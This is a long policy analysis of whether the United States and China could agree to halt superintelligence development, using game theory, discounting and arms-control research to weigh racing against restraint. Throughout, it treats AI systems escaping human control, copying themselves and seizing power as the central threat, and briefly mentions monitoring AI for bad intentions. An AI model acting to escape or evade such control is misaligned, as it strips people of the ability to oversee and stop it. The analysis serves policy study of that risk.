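Chinese institutions have acknowledged the danger in official documents. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. That September, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risk that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner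 Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign scientists in calling for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

These documents are strong evidence that Chinese officials have heard of the danger, but weaker evidence that Chinese leaders would give up much to avoid it. The framework lists loss of control among many more ordinary risks, such as biased or illegal content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of political censorship or foreign hackers. Xi Jinping's calls in 2026 to keep AI under human control are clearer, because he names the outcome he wants to prevent.

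### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Many American arguments for racing assume that China is already trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, disputes this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, arguing that China's AI strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. In a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, traces part of the story to technology companies' advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress.

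Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that in 2024 an official American body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. The company had announced plans that February to invest more than $53 billion in cloud computing and AI infrastructure in general. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the roadmap and the investment to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Wu spoke before the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October,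 not shortly after as Roussel and colleagues report, so he was not defying that call.

At least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, openly wants to build superintelligence, so the ambition is no longer purely American. This does not prove that the Chinese government shares it, since a company may talk about superintelligence to attract investors and engineers, as American companies do. But the government has not stopped Alibaba, and could probably take over the project if it succeeded.

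Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about who spread the story of a race, even if true, does not settle whether China is racing. American companies had commercial reasons to promote the story, but China could still have a secret project or start one later. The available evidence favours his view that the Chinese state has not made superintelligence a national goal, though a secret project would leave little public evidence.

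American leaders will act on what they believe about China, whether or not they are right. If they are sure China is racing, they will expect it to break any agreement and see no point in making one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may then feel forced to join a race it had not entered.

### American officials before and after the events of 2026

American officials took the danger seriously before Trump's second term, though they also worried about China. In October 2023, Joe Biden signed an order that required developers to share safety test results with the government. In January 2025, his departing national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told Axios that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China won the race.

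Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, Vance discussed a possible pause and worried that China might not pause too, which suggests he might accept restraint if he could be sure China would do the same. The administration's AI Action Plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*, but it also called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

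The new models and security failures of 2026 did not clearly change the US leadership's position. Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax after the Hugging Face intrusion, and though his later remarks were milder, he said nothing definite about loss of control. Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 *New York Times* headline, "As fears of A.I. catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers".

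### Whether perceived risk is rising

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would bring a moratorium closer to their self-interest. They cite a March 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a statement two months later that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite 2023 American polls in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and 61 per cent thought AI threatened humanity. Their evidence from governments is Biden's order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed.

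This evidence shows that concern was widespread in 2023 and 2024, but not that it rose steadily. A single poll cannot show a trend, and two polls with different questions cannot show one reliably. The US government, which supplied much of the official evidence, has since changed course. Biden's order is no longer in effect, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American safety institute, dropping the word "safety". Almost none of the evidence concerns Chinese leaders, although a moratorium would need their agreement too.

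The surveys also do not measure C, because a poll about "concern" mixes how bad a disaster would be with how likely it is. If leaders come to think a disaster would be terrible but very unlikely, they may race more readily.

Newer evidence partly supports Roussel and colleagues. In 2026 several heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, and Xi raised human control of AI directly with Trump. Perceived risk has probably risen among scientists and people who build AI. In the White House it appears to have fallen after Biden left, and Trump's public statements do not show that it has risen again.

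### How a government could show that it is sincere

A government that fears losing control of AI still has to convince its rival that its fear is sincere, because a government that planned to race could make the same speeches. Talk helps people who already want to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another experiment on a shared loss, players who cared about the group kept cooperating longer when they could communicate, but committed free riders ignored the messages.

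The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* that a state can build trust by sending a costly signal, which is a step that a trustworthy state would accept but an untrustworthy one would hesitate to take.

Imagine that Beijing sees an even chance that Washington is sincere. Washington then opens its largest data centres to inspectors. Beijing thinks that a sincere government would do this with a probability of 80 per cent and a pretending one with a probability of 10 per cent. Its confidence that Washington is sincere should rise to

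(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89 per cent

If Beijing expects a sincere government to pause, this is well above the 70 per cent it needed in the first example. A speech that both kinds of government would give leaves its confidence at 50 per cent.

Finding a step of the right size is difficult. Abandoning a lead would convince almost anybody, but even a sincere government would refuse to do so if it feared domination by its rival. Kydd argues that states build trust by taking steps that an exploiter would rather not take, but that are small enough that they can survive if the other side takes advantage. He interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions near the end of the Cold War as such steps.

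Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing alignment research would signal a wish to avoid a race. But a government that intended to race might share it too, since it would lose little by giving away a method that only improves safety. Publishing a frank report on an accident at one of the country's own laboratories could be more convincing, since it would embarrass the government and help its critics.

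A warning about safety can look like a trick to slow a competitor down if the state giving it sacrifices nothing itself. Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If Washington asked China to slow down for safety, Beijing could take the request as part of the same policy. Americans can be equally suspicious when China, which is behind in AI, appeals for restraint.

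Governments have treated climate science similarly. *The global politics of scientific consensus* argues that states dispute the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for them, to strengthen their bargaining position. Yet pairs of governments that settled such a dispute were more likely to agree in the treaty talks that followed, and this effect faded over time. A joint American and Chinese assessment of AI risk would probably involve similar bargaining. It would also let each government hear the warning from its own scientists, whom it has less reason to suspect of working for its rival.

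## How far ahead leaders look

A leader can believe that a superintelligence may escape control, fear this more than defeat, and still race because he expects the escape to come after he leaves office. Restraint has immediate drawbacks, such as slower growth and angry AI companies. Its main benefit is preventing a catastrophe that is perhaps many years away. Whether restraint serves a leader's interest therefore depends partly on how much he cares about the future.

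### Discounting and time in office

Economists describe concern for the future with a discount factor, the value today of one unit received a year from now. With a factor of 0.97, a harm ten years away counts for about 74 per cent as much as the same harm today.

Suppose a nation has that discount factor of 0.97. Its leader is equally patient, but he has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing office and cares only about what happens while he holds it. His factor is 0.97 × 0.8, or 0.776, so he gives the harm ten years away only 8 per cent of the weight he would give it today. Assuming that he cares only about his time in office is harsh, since an escaped superintelligence could also kill him after he leaves. But it fits the political rewards, because voters feel a slower economy before the next election and never see the disaster that restraint prevented.

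Discounting can change which game two states are in. Roussel and colleagues' model doesn't specify when victory or loss of control would happen. Suppose two states are level, with σ = 0.2 and W = 1 as in the earlier examples, and one leader considers losing control twice as bad as a safe victory is good, so C is 2. He will pause if he trusts his rival to pause. But if he expects the rewards of victory at once and the loss of control five years later, and his annual discount factor is 0.8, C falls to 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66. That is below the threshold of 0.76, so he races whatever his rival does.

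This calculation shrinks the harm by the same proportion each year, but people don't discount at a constant rate. *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* (Streich and Levy, 2007) reviews evidence that people discount the immediate future very steeply and later periods less, and that their preferences can reverse as a result.

For example, a pause might set a leader back 6 units at first and benefit him by 10 a year later. If he counts everything beyond the present at half its value, a pause that starts next year looks worthwhile today, because he weighs a loss of 3 against a benefit of 5. When next year comes, he counts the loss at its full 6 and the benefit still at 5, so he wants to postpone. He could sincerely propose the same pause every year and never begin it.

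Other habits on Streich and Levy's list are more encouraging. People discount large payoffs less than small ones and losses less than gains, and losing control of AI would be a very large loss. They also like outcomes that improve over time, which suits a policy with early sacrifices and later benefits. A government may not share these habits, though, since a leader decides with advisers and under pressure from interest groups.

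### Edelstein on short-sighted cooperation

Short time horizons can also lead rivals to cooperate. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, finds that declining powers often cooperate with rising ones, despite the common expectation that they will fight before they are overtaken. He describes "now-or-later dilemmas", in which a state can deal with a long-term problem immediately or postpone doing so. In the 1920s, Britain was too absorbed in its economic troubles to address the threat that Germany might pose later, while Germany had to decide whether to press its claims immediately or wait. Their choices led to unexpected cooperation.

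According to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, Edelstein expects cooperation when a patient rising power meets an established power seeking quick gains. The article applies this to the years when Deng Xiaoping's China hid its capabilities and the United States traded with it.

AI safety requires a different kind of cooperation. Short-sighted leaders in Washington might sell chips to China or exchange testing methods with it, because the benefits come soon and they ignore what a stronger China might do in ten years. The same leaders would reject a moratorium, which requires large sacrifices immediately. If they looked further ahead, they would take loss of control more seriously, but they would also worry more about Chinese power. Tingley finds that valuing the future more gives a state more reason to choose destructive conflict when it expects its bargaining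 strength to decline. Longer horizons could therefore make a race, or an attack on a rival's project, more attractive.

Edelstein's theory is hard to test. In the Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Albert Wolf objects that the book gives no way to measure how far ahead a leader looks. Without a separate measure, a historian may infer a short horizon from the same cooperation it is supposed to explain. Edelstein admits in a Georgetown College interview, *Summer Reading* (2018), that he sees time horizons everywhere. He also leaves open whether a horizon belongs to a state or to its leader.

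### Elected leaders and autocrats

Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. Xi Jinping has no date by which he must leave office, since China's legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018. This might suggest that Xi can look further ahead.

But a ruler who has been in power for a long time may not expect to stay there much longer. He may have survived by concentrating on the next threat to his position. He may also have more to fear from removal than an elected leader, who can usually retire in safety. Suppose restraint on AI slowed growth and angered powerful officials, raising an autocrat's yearly chance of being overthrown from 2 to 4 per cent. Over ten years, his chance of being overthrown would rise from 18 to 34 per cent. If he expected to die in prison after losing power, he might refuse to restrain AI even though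 he had no election to win.

Elections also affect some presidents more than others. A president in a final term has little time to enjoy the benefits of restraint, but he can accept an unpopular agreement without risking re-election. Edelstein said in 2018 that Trump had very short time horizons and wanted results that benefited him immediately. He also said the United States would probably be thinking short-term anyway because it saw China and Russia as growing threats. His view of Trump is an outsider's impression from the first term and does not establish how Trump would weigh a danger to his own life.

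The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that the type of government determines how far ahead leaders look. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, observes that until the later Gorbachev years, neither American nor Soviet leaders worried much that the other side was too impatient or unstable to keep a deal. He doubts that personal impatience explains much of the variation between states, and points instead to elections, unstable governments and changing domestic pressures. He cites Beth Simmons, who used government instability as a rough measure of time horizons in her study of interwar monetary cooperation, but expected it to explain only a small part of the results.

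### When the danger might arrive

A short horizon matters less if the danger is close. With a constant 5 per cent chance of loss of control each year, the chance that it happens within a three-year term is

1 − 0.95³ = 14 per cent

For a danger that can strike at any moment at a rate of 0.3 a year, the formula is 1 − e^(−0.3 × 3), which gives 59 per cent. (A rate of 0.3 means about a 26 per cent chance in any one year, because part of the year may already have passed when the danger strikes.)

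| Danger | Chance within three years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance each year | 3% | 10% |
| 5% chance each year | 14% | 40% |
| Rate of 0.3 a year | 59% | 95% |

For a leader who ignores everything after his three years, a policy of restraint that completely removes the danger is worthwhile in the second row only if loss of control is at least seven times as bad as what he gives up through restraint. In the third row, it need only be 1.7 times as bad.

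The chance of disaster may also grow as AI improves. If it is 1 per cent in the first year and doubles every year, the chance over the first three years is only about 7 per cent. If nothing goes wrong by then, the chance over the next three is about 47 per cent. The leader who can prevent the disaster most easily may then have much less personal reason to do so than his successor.

Forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ by decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When Grace's team asked instead about the full automation of occupations, the date moved to 2116, although the two questions describe similar achievements. AI has advanced a great deal since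 the survey, so the same researchers might give earlier dates today.

If the chance of arrival is the same every year, an even chance by 2047, counted from 2023, means a chance of just under 3 per cent a year, or about 8 per cent in a three-year term. For the later date, the chance per term is about 2 per cent. The chance of losing control is smaller than the chance of arrival. If each arrival carried the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, a leader who accepted the 2047 date would face a risk of only about 1.2 per cent during a three-year term.

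Lesser disasters may come sooner. Geoffrey Hinton has forecast an accident on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, which is within Trump's term. Believing that forecast would give a leader a selfish reason to improve safety, even if he thought superintelligence was decades away.

### How a near danger weakens retaliation

When a prisoner's dilemma repeats, a state can deter cheating by threatening to race in every later round. Suppose each state gets 3 a round when both hold back and 1 when both race. A state that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Let d be the discount factor from one round to the next. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 at first and 1 in every later round, so it is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

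d ≥ 0.5

At d = 0.7, keeping it is worth 10 and cheating is worth about 7.3, so the threat works.

If each round also carries a 30 per cent chance that one side wins for good and ends the game, the next round takes place only 70 per cent of the time. The effective discount factor then falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Keeping the agreement is now worth 5.88 and cheating 5.96, so cooperation fails. A state has less reason to fear punishment for cheating if the game may end before the other side can punish it.

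Streich and Levy show that steep discounting of the immediate future makes cooperation harder than the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested in his work on repeated games. In the example, if leaders halve the value of all later rounds, on top of ordinary discounting, the discount factor required for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A 5 per cent chance of a final victory each round is then enough to break the agreement at d = 0.7.

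These calculations assume that the game is equally likely to end whether the states hold back or race, and that their conduct does not affect who wins. A moratorium would change that. If neither side can win while both hold back, keeping the agreement is worth 10 again. Cheating is still worth 5.96 if the end of the game is worth nothing on average, so the threat of punishment deters it. A real halt would delay the end of the race and preserve time to punish a breach, as long as neither side could win before the other noticed the cheating. An agreement that only made development safer would do less to preserve that time.

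In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose a pace each round and collect returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. The paper concludes that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. But under its formula, a low chance of arrival can also make cooperation harder when the shared harm from reckless development is high.

In the earlier example with a shared cost of 3, accelerating alone left a country 1.2 worse off when AGI arrived. Suppose accelerating also gives the country an extra 2 in each round before then, and that each country must choose one pace for the whole race. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, nine rounds pass on average before it does, so accelerating gains 18 and loses 1.2. At a 70 per cent chance, the average wait is less than half a round. The gain falls to about 0.9, which is less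 than the 1.2 loss, so a country that trusts its rival to be cautious does better to be cautious too.

A near danger can therefore strengthen the motive for restraint while weakening the threat of punishment. The motive matters more if leaders fear loss of control enough to hold back whenever their rival does. If they would cheat even a rival they trusted, restraint depends on the threat of punishment, which short timelines may remove.

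### Fearon on bargaining over a long future

Leaders who look far ahead are easier to deter from cheating, but Fearon argues that they also bargain harder. Before two states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one. In his model, both states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each favors a different one. They hold out until one gives way, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the agreed terms.

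If one deal is worth 1 more a year to a state than another, and the deal lasts indefinitely, the difference is worth 10 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 50 at 2 per cent. A patient state therefore gains more from holding out for the better deal and loses less by waiting. In Fearon's numerical example, each year without an agreement loses each side five times the annual difference between the deals. Even when bargaining is at its slowest, the chance of agreement within a year is 63 per cent at a discount rate of 10 per cent. At 2 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent, and the average wait grows from one year to five.

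Fearon finds this kind of reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued against giving up the advantage of a stronger economy for little in return, because the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely. Deadlines can shorten such contests. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority from Congress expired. But Fearon acknowledges that the evidence is biased. Governments seldom negotiate seriously when they expect cheating to ruin any deal, so a study of serious negotiations will make disputes over terms look more important than fear of cheating.

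A moratorium would raise this problem sharply because it could freeze one country's lead. If the United States were ahead, it would prefer to stop at current levels, while China might demand time to catch up, access to chips or a share of the benefits from American systems. The longer they expected the freeze to last, the more each would gain from better terms. Either might also stall, hoping to improve its position in the race during the talks. But the danger should also encourage both to settle quickly, because losing control of AI before they signed would leave them no benefits to divide.

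Unequal terms would also be harder to enforce. Suppose an agreement produces benefits of 1 a year, a state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other side finds out, and each side then loses 1 a year. With a discount rate of 0.3, a state that receives half the benefits will keep the agreement if its rival would discover cheating within about 2.3 years. A state that receives only a tenth will keep it if its rival would discover cheating within about 1.5 years. If a freeze gave China the smaller share, the United States would have to speed up inspections or offer China more.

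### What could lengthen a leader's horizon

Some leaders care how history will judge them, which could lead a president to accept sacrifices whose benefits come after he leaves office. A public signing ceremony would help, because he would get credit for the agreement even though nobody could see the disaster it prevented. But he might equally want to be remembered as the president who won the AI race.

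Armies, ministries and China's Communist Party outlast individual leaders, and their officials can keep an agreement working after the people who signed it have gone. But these institutions' long-term interests do not always favour restraint. Fearon cites Matthew Evangelista's view that in the 1950s President Eisenhower and Dulles considered the arms race costly, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not, because it served their institutional interests. Officials also have limited power to protect a policy from a new leader, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's AI order.

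Leaders need less foresight to support an agreement whose benefits arrive while they are in office. For example, a warning system for AI accidents could prevent a power failure next year, which would benefit a leader with three years left. If an agreement requires greater sacrifices, negotiators could add an early reward, such as a trade concession that begins when both sides stop training more capable systems.

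A short, renewable freeze might be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. In Fearon's model, states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, because they gain less by holding out for better terms. But a fixed expiry date could undermine cooperation. Abraham and colleagues note that when players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it and, working backwards, no reason to cooperate in any earlier round. Fearon considers this result fragile, because it can disappear if the players are unsure when the game will end. Negotiators could therefore make a temporary freeze continue automatically unless one side gives notice, so that neither government knows which year will be the last.

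## Why a recognised common interest may not be enough

Suppose American and Chinese leaders both believe a superintelligence could escape control, fear that more than defeat, and expect it while they are in office. Many critics of cooperation think the two countries would still race. They point to the rivalry, the difficulty of checking an agreement, the advantages of being ahead when the danger arrives, and the people at home who profit from racing.

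### Relative gains

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states judge a deal partly by how much it helps the other party. No world government protects them, and today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. A state may therefore refuse an agreement that would make it richer or safer if its rival would gain more. Grieco put this in a formula. If a state's own payoff is V and its partner's is W, the state values the outcome at

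U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much it minds a gap. He expected k to be small between allies and large between old enemies.

In the trust dilemma described earlier, each state gets 10 if both hold back, and a state that races alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0. If a state also cares about its lead over its rival, with weight k relative to its own payoff, racing alone is worth 2 + 2k to it. Joint restraint is still worth 10 because it leaves no gap. The state would therefore be tempted to race only if k were greater than 4, meaning it cared more than four times as much about the gap as about its own payoff.

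Concern about relative gains becomes more dangerous as the prize grows. Suppose that, for each side, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat −1, loss of control −9 and joint restraint 0. A state that ignores the gap between its payoff and its rival's will race against a restrained rival only if it puts the chance of losing control below 10 per cent. If it gives that gap the same weight as its own payoff (k = 1), the winner's 2-point lead raises the value of victory to 3 and the limit to 25 per cent. Two governments that equally fear losing control may therefore accept different levels of risk, because one cares more about its position relative to its rival.

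Losing control of AI would ruin both states and leave neither ahead. The states Grieco describes would still want to avoid it, whereas a state that cared only about its relative position would not mind whether both prospered or both perished. Grieco's states care about survival, and they mind a rival's gains because a stronger rival might one day threaten it.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that this threat is real if a rival could use its larger gain in a war worth fighting. If war would be too destructive, the gain cannot do much harm. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, and if Fearon is right that AI will not change this, each could accept a deal that helped the other somewhat more. But if a superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, falling behind in AI might be fatal.

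A moratorium that held would stop both countries before they built such a system. One country might be behind in weaker AI, but its nuclear weapons would still protect it. By Powell's condition, the two countries would therefore have less reason to fear unequal gains under a moratorium than under an agreement that only slows development. They would still worry about who would be ahead if the moratorium ended.

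Duncan Snidal found in 1991 that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when only two states are involved and they already face a prisoner's dilemma. With many states, a country that refuses a deal because one partner would gain more may fall behind all the others who accept it. The AI race is close to the two-state case, so whether concern about relative gains would prevent an agreement depends heavily on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

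### What a freeze does to the leader and the laggard

Negotiators could freeze AI development in two ways. A halt would stop both countries where they stand, while a cap would forbid systems above a certain level of capability but let a country below that level keep working until it reached it. Suppose American systems score 100 on some scale and Chinese ones 80. Washington would prefer a halt, which would preserve its 20-point lead, and Beijing would prefer a cap at 100, which would let China catch up.

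But each government should compare a freeze with the race it expects without one. If Washington expects its lead to grow from 20 to 60, a freeze at 20 leaves it 40 worse off in relative terms. If it expects China to draw level, the same freeze leaves it 20 better off. For Beijing, the gains and losses are reversed. If both governments are confident, Washington expects to pull away and Beijing expects to catch up, so both see a freeze as a relative loss. If both are pessimistic, they see it as a relative gain.

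At present both sides seem fairly confident. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. He adds that most reports on Chinese thinking describe experts who do not see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. These experts see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model. This confidence reduces the danger of war, but it also makes a freeze less attractive to both sides.

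A greater fear of losing control would change the comparison, because a government that expects the race to end with nobody in control does not expect to finish with a lead, even if it expects to do well until then.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Arms races are expensive, but states seldom agree to end them. Katzke and Futerman draw on an explanation from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but whatever it reveals may also help the other side in a war. Inspectors who check that a base holds no banned missiles will also see which weapons it does hold and how soldiers guard them. If the inspections needed to make an agreement credible would reveal too much, a state may prefer to go on arming.

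Sometimes no level of access satisfies both sides. Beijing might trust an American halt only if its inspectors could visit at least 60 per cent of the large data centres in the United States, while the Pentagon might believe that visits to more than 40 per cent would reveal where its own AI systems run and how to disable them. The two governments then could not agree, even though both wanted the halt and neither intended to cheat. If inspectors could learn more from each visit, Beijing might require only 35 per cent. Washington might also accept 60 per cent if it became more afraid of losing control.

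Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied which technologies cause this problem. All of those they consider are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. It matters how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to examine the technology closely if the uses look alike, and when the technology is widespread, a close examination also exposes a great deal else about the country.

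In their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe write that AI has both disadvantages, which puts it in a "dead zone" for arms control. By contrast, they write, governments have let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear power plants, sometimes very intrusively, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the country's conventional forces. To check a general-purpose AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how people use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for a similar agency to inspect such models.

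### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can observe during construction. They also point out that no army or economy depends on a superintelligence before it exists, so inspectors would not have to examine a working part of a country's defences. Governments could further limit what inspections reveal about their militaries by training the largest systems on separate computers from those that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add to the evidence from satellites.

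A satellite can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Companies use the largest data centres to train commercial models, and some openly hope to reach superintelligence by improving one model after another. For several years, a government that wanted superintelligence might do almost the same work as a company that wanted a better office assistant. The government's project would look different from a hospital's or a bank's use of AI, but perhaps not from work on the next commercial model.

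Distinguishing civilian from military AI matters less if the treaty covers both. An escaped system would be dangerous whether a company or an army had trained it, so negotiators could forbid all training above a certain amount of computation. Inspectors would then have to measure how much computation a project used, but not discover its purpose. This would avoid much of the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe, though inspectors might still see secrets in data centres that did several kinds of work. Both countries would also have to give up the most advanced commercial models as well as any secret military ones. Katzke and Futerman's hope of controlling superintelligence while leaving civilian AI mostly alone is therefore doubtful for the most advanced systems, where civilian development overlaps with the work the treaty would restrict.

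Better algorithms are a more serious threat to inspection because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If the requirement halved every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,000 in five years, and inspectors who could easily find the larger project might miss the smaller one. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that much more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run actors will be able to develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

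Governments could respond by lowering the permitted amount of computation each year, but every reduction would affect more ordinary businesses and require more inspections. Governments could also restrict research on algorithms, but such research leaves far fewer visible traces than a data centre does. Counting chips could probably support a moratorium for some years but not forever. Those years might be enough if researchers used them to learn how to control more capable systems.

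This dispute is partly about what arms control would achieve. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the United States and China will reach each major advance at about the same time, so neither will have long to exploit a lead. If so, a treaty would save them from a costly competition rather than a decisive defeat, and governments will not reveal much to get it. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would decide the fate of both countries, so governments should accept considerable exposure. Someone who doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage might still agree that governments should accept this exposure, because loss of control could ruin both countries even if they were level.

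Vaynman and Volpe propose "AI cartels", in which leading states and companies would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or safety protocols. This would make later limits on weapons easier to check. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from profitable markets. But such a cartel would do little to prevent loss of control, since a civilian system could comply with all its rules and still escape human control.

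### Racing for the sake of safety

Some who take loss of control seriously conclude that the United States should go faster. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that only a healthy lead would give democratic countries a margin for error when superintelligence arrives. They could then "cash in" part of that lead by slowing down to do more work on alignment. He considers a lead of one or two years reasonable for this, but not a month or two. He also wants the United States to use its strength to set the terms of an international regime to stop superintelligence from spreading, and thinks only American leadership could realistically produce one.

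One advantage of the plan is that a country far enough ahead can slow down without relying on its rival's promises or admitting the rival's inspectors. Another is that it may use the time better. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) acknowledges that safety researchers may learn most from systems close to the dangerous level, and that those systems could do some of the research themselves. A month of safety work just before superintelligence might then achieve as much as many months of work today.

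The American Enterprise Institute objects that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, which also assumes that a lead is valuable. If only the United States stopped, it would lose its lead and any chance to use it to work on safety. The objection is much weaker against a halt that binds China too. It then depends on whether China could cheat for long enough to get ahead, and so again on how well inspection works.

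Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state loses time for safety work by racing to gain its lead. Suppose that ten more generations of AI separate today's systems from superintelligence, and that each would normally last a year. If racing halves this to six months, researchers lose five years of studying the intermediate systems. A leader that paused for a year at the end would regain only one of those years. Racing and then pausing would make sense if that final year were worth more than the five lost, but nobody knows whether it would be.

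A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows why safety research needs the ability to stop. In this model, there is a limit to how capable an AI each developer can build safely, and safety research raises that limit. Testing shows how close the developer's systems are to it. But a warning is useful only if the developer can then hold back, and competition makes that harder. Many methods of monitoring AI for signs of bad intentions also depend on people being able to stop a system when they detect such signs.

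Aschenbrenner's leader is supposed to regain this ability by being ahead, but it would first have to know how far ahead it was. If American intelligence put the lead at anywhere from three to fifteen months, a cautious president could use only three months of it without risking second place. Secrecy on both sides would make such estimates less reliable. The president would also have to resist people who wanted to use the lead for something else. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team meant to work on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it never kept the promise. A government might be more reliable than a company, but the example shows how easily resources promised for safety can go elsewhere.

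A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the leading AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined attack by a major state. A rival that could steal a finished model would fall behind much less than the leader expected. It might also copy some of a model's abilities by training another system on the model's answers, a method known as distillation. The rival would still need enough chips to run and improve a stolen model, so theft would not necessarily make the two countries equal.

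Their other objection is that alignment would not remove the dangers of war and a coup, which Katzke and Futerman also describe. Rapid change could also break down institutions that societies depend on. Legislation and public debate are slow, and more months of technical work by the leading country would not necessarily speed them up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first assign payoffs to the race as its advocates see it. Two states that hold back get 3 each and two that race get 2 each, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. After setting out the dangers, they lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1. This makes a race worse for both states, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma in which restraint is not rational, because a state still gets more by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0).

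To change that, racing alone has to be worth less than 3. Their arguments give reasons to lower its value, since a lone racer also risks misalignment, misuse and attack, and its lead may not be decisive. If racing alone were worth 4 with a decisive advantage and 2 without one, its expected value would fall below 3 when the chance of a decisive advantage was below 50%. The game would then be a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not settle whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They deny that any rival is certain to race, because a rival's choice will depend partly on what the state does.

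Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would do nothing while it fell behind. They also fear that success could make people careless. Governments have come to act as if nuclear deterrence will always work because it has worked so far, and they might treat the first well-behaved AGI as proof that its successors would be safe.

### Companies, investors and armed services

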